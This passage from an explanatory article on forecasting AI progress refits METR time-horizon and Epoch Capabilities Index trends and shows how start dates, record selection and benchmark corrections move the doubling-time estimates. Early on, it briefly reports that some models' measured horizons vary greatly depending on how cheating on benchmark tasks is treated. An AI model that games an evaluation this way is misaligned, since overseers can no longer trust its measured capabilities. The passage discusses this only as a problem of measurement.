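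A single conversion factor would have failed there. The changes given earlier (falls of 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and a rise of 55% for GPT-5) average to a factor of 0.76, using the geometric mean. Multiplying the old values by 0.76 would put GPT-5 at half its new value and the second GPT-4 version about 76% too high. The conversion has to vary with the strength of the model, so a forecaster needs several shared models, from weak to strong.

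Dropping the point is a last resort, but it makes sense for Sol. Sol set no record under METR's standard rule, so removing it leaves the running maximum unchanged. Neither of its higher values is sound enough to replace the record. A forecaster could fix a limit in advance, for example dropping any model whose horizon changes more than fourfold depending on how cheating is treated. This limit would keep GPT-5.4 and exclude Sol. If most new models exceeded the limit, the forecaster would have to end the series there and look for a benchmark that is harder to cheat on.

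## How much each choice moves the estimated trend

A forecaster can fit the trend with and without a doubtful result, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, to measure how much it changes the estimated trend. The same method works for every other choice, as long as the forecaster changes only one at a time.

Epoch AI's published copy of METR's time horizons for 33 models is a convenient test case. The values come from METR's older set of 170 tasks and predate a correction METR made in March 2026, so they are better for comparing the effects of each choice than for forecasting. Neither organisation published the fits in the next few paragraphs.

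### Refitting one series

Eleven models set a record between June 2024 and November 2025:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | +12% |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22.2 minutes | −12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29.6 minutes | −4% |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 39.2 minutes | −4% |
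| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56.1 minutes | −2% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 91.3 minutes | +24% |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 110.1 minutes | −1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 113.7 minutes | −11% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 137.3 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 161.8 minutes | −25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 288.9 minutes | +31% |

The least-squares method finds the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible. Its slope is

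m = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the release date in days, y is log2(h), and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For these eleven records, the top of the fraction is 2,223 and the bottom is 311,929, so the horizon grows by 0.00713 doublings a day. The doubling time, 1/m, is 140 days. Because the formula multiplies each y by the distance from the average date, records near either end of the series have the most influence.

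The next table changes one choice at a time. The last column shows when each fitted line reaches 167 hours, or one working month.

| Choice | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Line reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven records | 11 | 140 days | January 2028 |
| Leave out Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 148 days | March 2028 |
| Leave out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 | 133 days | November 2027 |
| Date o3 by its announcement | 10 | 148 days | February 2028 |
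| Suppose nobody had tested o1 or o3 | 11 | 141 days | January 2028 |
| Use every model, record or not | 24 | 132 days | January 2028 |
| Start with GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13 | 173 days | August 2028 |

Removing Opus 4.5 or Codex-Max changes the doubling time the most, and removing any one of the other nine records gives a result between those two. Codex-Max is a doubtful record under the plausibly-best filter because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a day earlier, and this table has no result for Gemini 3 Pro. But Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 came out five days apart and lie on opposite sides of the trend line, so removing both brings the doubling time back to 140 days.

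Moving o3's release date from April 2025 to December 2024 puts its 91-minute horizon three days after o1's 39-minute horizon, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer sets a record. The earlier date is wrong, since METR tested the version released in April, but using it shows that even a four-month error in one date changes the doubling time by only 8 days.

The series hardly changes without o1 and o3 because other models take their place. OpenAI released o4-mini, which has a horizon of 77 minutes, on the same day as o3, and Claude Opus 4 followed in May with a horizon of 86 minutes.

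Fitting the trend to every model gives a slightly shorter doubling time but a lower line, about 12 weeks behind the line through the records in the middle of the period. Despite its shorter doubling time, this line reaches the one-month mark slightly later than the line through the records.

These dates are not current forecasts. The first line gives 5.3 hours for February 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month on its newer tasks. The line would take another five and a half months to reach 12 hours, which is a larger shift than most of the choices in the table would make to the forecast.

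### The start date matters most

Starting the trend with GPT-4 adds only two records, GPT-4 itself and a version from November 2023, but it lengthens the doubling time from 140 to 173 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow 4.3-fold in a year instead of 6.1-fold, and about 19-fold in two years instead of about 37-fold.

The two early records have a large effect because growth was slower before June 2024. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 258 days. Later start dates make little difference. Starting with o1 in December 2024 gives a doubling time of 143 days.

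A start date can also create false records. In this table, no model from early 2024 beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4. If the forecaster discards everything before January 2024 before looking for records, three weaker models with horizons of 5 to 7 minutes count as records, and the estimated doubling time falls from 140 days to 125. Finding the records in the full table first and then choosing the period avoids this error.

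METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shows an even stronger effect. METR fitted its results from three start dates, with both sets of tasks:

| Start of series | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 series for the newer tasks borrows its earliest results from the older ones.)

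Switching to the newer tasks shortens the doubling time by 21% for the series starting in 2023. On the newer tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by 32%, and starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by 55%.

These differences are large enough to change how people describe the results. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the faster trend since 2024 as the most important news in METR's update. The rate in the title means a doubling about every 110 days. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a large share of computing costs. A forecaster can therefore accept the later start date without extending the fast rate for long.

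The later period may describe current progress better, but it has fewer data points. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. In January 2026, one of that paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons.

Individual models also affect the estimated trend more over short periods. In Epoch AI's copy of the older data, the six records from o3 to Opus 4.5 give a doubling time of 164 days. Removing Codex-Max lowers it to 131 days, and removing Opus 4.5 raises it to 258. The same removals change the longer series' doubling time by at most 8 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that METR's results show a trend over several years but are too noisy over shorter periods.

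### METR's own sensitivity checks

Kwa and colleagues tested how random errors affected the date on which AI systems would reach one-month tasks. They made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error:

- They drew new samples of tasks, of runs and of models.
- They tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the success curves.
- They multiplied the human time for each task by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied.

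The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. With only the 2024–2025 trend, about half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. Changing the start date therefore moved the forecast by roughly the full width of the original interval.

The success level mattered much less. The doubling time was 207 days for 50% horizons and 204 days for 80% horizons, although the 80% horizons themselves were much shorter.

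### The same models on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days. The SWE-bench data cover only late 2023 and 2024, so it is fairer to compare this figure with the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for models from 2024 than with the seven months of METR's main trend, which people often use.

The paper lists horizons for six models on both sets of tasks:

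| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

A line fitted to each column gives a doubling time of about 158 days on METR's tasks and 71 days on SWE-bench Verified. The models and dates are the same, so the difference comes from the tasks and the human completion times assigned to them.

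Kwa and colleagues suspected a problem with the human time estimates. SWE-bench's reviewers had estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR times people who are new to it. Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes as the human time for tasks in the "under 15 minutes" group. Their own contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these tasks, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes.

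This error makes the trend steeper because weaker models mostly solve the easiest tasks. If those tasks take people eight times as long as estimated, the weaker models' horizons are greatly underestimated, while those of stronger models depend more on longer tasks. The contractors' two tasks in the one-to-four-hour group took about as long as expected. Six timed tasks are too few to correct the whole benchmark, but they are good reason to distrust the 70-day figure.

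### The March 2026 correction

In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its time horizon calculation. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the program that fitted each model's success curve penalized large values of the slope β, which made every curve too flat. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizon of some strong models by 20%.

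Both errors made the trend steeper. If the error in the worked example had grown steadily from zero in June 2024 to 20% in November 2025, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 140 days to about 154. This is probably near the upper end of the effect, because 20% was the largest change for any recent model.

METR then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation:

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
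|---|---|
| Use a different success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cap every task's human time at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for random errors in human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Draw a new sample of similar tasks | often up to twice as high or half as high |

The choice of success curve matters because strong models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

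Random errors in human times also tend to exaggerate the longest horizons, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

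Using only private tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 almost entirely because it excludes RE-Bench, whose five tasks in METR's set are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so METR thought the high scores were probably genuine. Even so, a few tasks can greatly change the apparent speed of progress. The rise from Lee's 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implied a doubling time of three months. Using the private-task estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time to 4.8 months.

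METR concluded that reasonable choices generally kept the results within its confidence intervals, and that the sample of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. This is true of individual horizons, but the choices in the table mostly lower the newest models' horizons, so a trend ending with those models is more likely to be too steep than too flat.

### A break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

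If growth changed speed, the forecaster can fit two lines and let the data choose where they meet. Epoch AI did this with the ECI, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The running maximum contained 17 of them. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, fitted two connected lines at each, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
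|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, AIC and BIC, and two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, two lines scored better in 90% of the samples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. This is fairly strong evidence that growth sped up, but the 17-month interval for the break is too wide to help much in identifying a cause. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so growth may instead have sped up gradually.

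Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits separate trend lines, which rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The ratio, about 2.3, is larger than in the earlier analysis, even though the faster rate is lower. One likely reason is that separate lines do not have to meet. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above the other one. The earlier analysis used connected lines, which cannot jump, so it had to account for any sudden gain with a steeper slope. The later analysis also used newer data.

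A single line through all the records hides the change almost completely. The September table has 18 records from GPT-4 to June 2026. A line fitted to them rises by 13.6 points a year, although the ECI rose by only 11.2 points a year between the first record and the last. The line is steeper because 13 of the 18 records date from September 2024 or later, and least squares gives every record the same weight. It puts GPT-4 at about 117, nine points below its actual value. When releases become more frequent, fitting a line to the running maximum gives more weight to the recent period, whether or not the forecaster intends it.

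Epoch AI's scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the average growth between them is always 17.7 points a year. Resampling cannot change that figure, so the interval for growth after the break is probably too narrow. The ratio of the growth rates before and after the break is more informative than either rate in points.

### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

A forecaster using an index should also check whether its trend depends on a single benchmark. For the ECI, this would mean removing each of the 59 benchmarks in turn, re-estimating every model's capability, finding the new records and refitting the trend. The forecaster should look mainly at the ratio of growth before and after the break, because the fixed values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would hide a change in overall speed.

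Removing a benchmark can have a large effect even if its scores look ordinary. If it is one of the few with results from both old and new models, removing it leaves little evidence of how far apart the two groups are. But removing one of several similar mathematics benchmarks may change almost nothing, because the others contain the same information. The forecaster should therefore also try removing whole groups, such as all the mathematics benchmarks or all benchmarks with self-reported scores.

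In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI analysed four measures separately. It found that growth had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but it found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained models for such conditions, though it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The exception matters because the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and reward works well.

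### What the usual error bars leave out

For the eleven records in the worked example, the textbook 95% interval for the doubling time is 123 to 163 days. Every change to a single model leaves the estimate inside this interval, but starting with GPT-4 moves it outside, to 173 days. The interval estimates how much the slope would vary with different random errors around the same line. It does not account for uncertainty about whether the line should start earlier, whether Codex-Max belongs in the series, or whether someone should have tested another model.

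METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, so they show how much the estimated trend depends on the particular tasks. For the trend since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days on the newer tasks. The intervals leave out uncertainty from the list of models, their dates and the treatment of cheating, because these stay the same in every sample.

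The textbook interval also assumes that the errors are independent, but a record exists only because it beat every earlier result. Even without any progress, a running maximum would rise. If 24 equally able models came out in random order and their scores differed only by luck, the average number of records would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24 ≈ 3.8

A line through those records would slope upwards even if nothing had improved. In the METR data, 11 of the 24 models set records, far more than luck would normally produce. So the growth is real, but the calculation shows why forecasters cannot treat records as ordinary random draws.

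The records also depend on the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of METR's older tasks took people between one and four hours. Five of the eleven records, from o3 to Codex-Max, fall in that range, so their estimated horizons depend heavily on how models did on those 14 tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI systems, all five horizons are too long, and the middle of the series is too high relative to its ends.

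Errors that affect every model equally do not change the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single horizon estimate. Such errors can also make two models' intervals overlap even when one model is clearly better. To compare two models fairly, the forecaster should calculate the difference between their horizons in each sample of tasks, since an easy sample raises both horizons.

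Resampling models can capture some of the uncertainty about selection if the forecaster identifies the record-setting models again in each sample, as Epoch AI did for the intervals in its ECI analysis. If a sample omits Opus 4.5, another model may become a record, as o4-mini did when o3 was missing. Resampling only the original list of records leaves out these replacements.

### Reporting a grid of choices

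Instead of hiding the choices behind one interval, a forecaster can fit every reasonable combination. With two start dates, two decisions about Codex-Max and two dates for o3, the worked example has eight combinations:

| Treatment of doubtful results | Start in June 2024 | Start in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Codex-Max, date o3 by release | 140 days | 173 days |
| Drop Codex-Max, date o3 by release | 133 days | 171 days |
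| Keep Codex-Max, date o3 by announcement | 148 days | 173 days |
| Drop Codex-Max, date o3 by announcement | 139 days | 170 days |

The choices about Codex-Max and o3 change the doubling time by up to 15 days in the shorter series and by less than 3 days in the longer one. The choice of start date changes it by 25 to 38 days, so a forecaster with limited time should spend most of it justifying the start date.

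The average of the eight results, 156 days, has no special meaning because it depends on how many versions of each choice the forecaster included. Adding three more treatments of o3 could change the average without adding any evidence. The range is not a confidence interval either, because nobody knows how likely each combination is to be right. The forecaster can give each start date a probability, with reasons, and weight the results by those probabilities.

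A grid should include only choices the forecaster would defend. The exercise includes dating o3 by its announcement to show the size of the effect, but a real forecast should leave that option out.

Each fit still has random error, so the forecaster can resample the data within each combination of choices and report the resulting intervals next to the central estimates. Readers can ignore the details if every combination leads to the same practical conclusion. Otherwise, the table shows which choice is responsible for the disagreement.

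Epoch AI's April 2026 report is a good template for a larger grid. It combined four measures of capability, four ways of preparing the data and eight types of curve, for 128 fits. Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, and decided in advance to focus on predictions up to six months ahead. It then left out one observation at a time, or a block of days in the daily series, and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these tests. Several kinds of accelerating curve passed, so Epoch AI reported that growth had sped up but did not claim to know the exact rate.

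### How AI 2027 combined three doubling times

Lifland and Jurkovic had similarly conflicting estimates when they wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025. They had three doubling times from METR's work: 7 months for the trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified. They considered the trend since 2019 the most robust but gave weight to the faster recent ones, and settled on a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

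The size of the disagreement becomes clear in a simplified version of their forecast. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Jurkovic's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, which is ten doublings away. Both forecasters also thought growth might speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, ten doublings take only about 6.5 times as long as the first:

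| Initial doubling time | Ten doublings at a constant rate | Ten doublings, each 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 25 months | 16 months |
| 3.5 months | 35 months | 23 months |
| 4.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 7 months | 70 months | 46 months |

At a constant rate, the choice between the fastest and slowest trend moves the date by almost four years. Using 4.5 months instead of 7 brings it forward by about two. (The full forecast also included adjustments for cost, speed, internal models and AI systems speeding up research.)

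The three doubling times are not independent evidence. The first two come from the same tasks, and the data since 2024 are part of the data since 2019. The SWE-bench figure uses many of the same models, and METR had already given a reason to think it was too low. The geometric mean of the other two is 4.9 months, so the SWE-bench figure may not have affected the median much. It may have had more effect on the lower end of the interval, which is exactly 2.5 months.

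METR's interval for the trend since 2019 ran from 166 to 240 days, or about 5.5 to 8 months, and covered random variation in tasks and runs. Lifland and Jurkovic were right to use a much wider one, which also allowed for uncertainty about which trend would continue. But combining the three figures into one distribution made it harder to see that most of the disagreement came from the start date and the benchmark. If they had given a separate forecast and probability for each trend, readers could have changed the weights.

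The disagreement remained after METR's January 2026 update. On the newer tasks, the doubling time was 6.5 months for the series since 2019, 4.3 months since 2023, and 2.9 months since 2024. The figure since 2023 is close to Lifland and Jurkovic's median.
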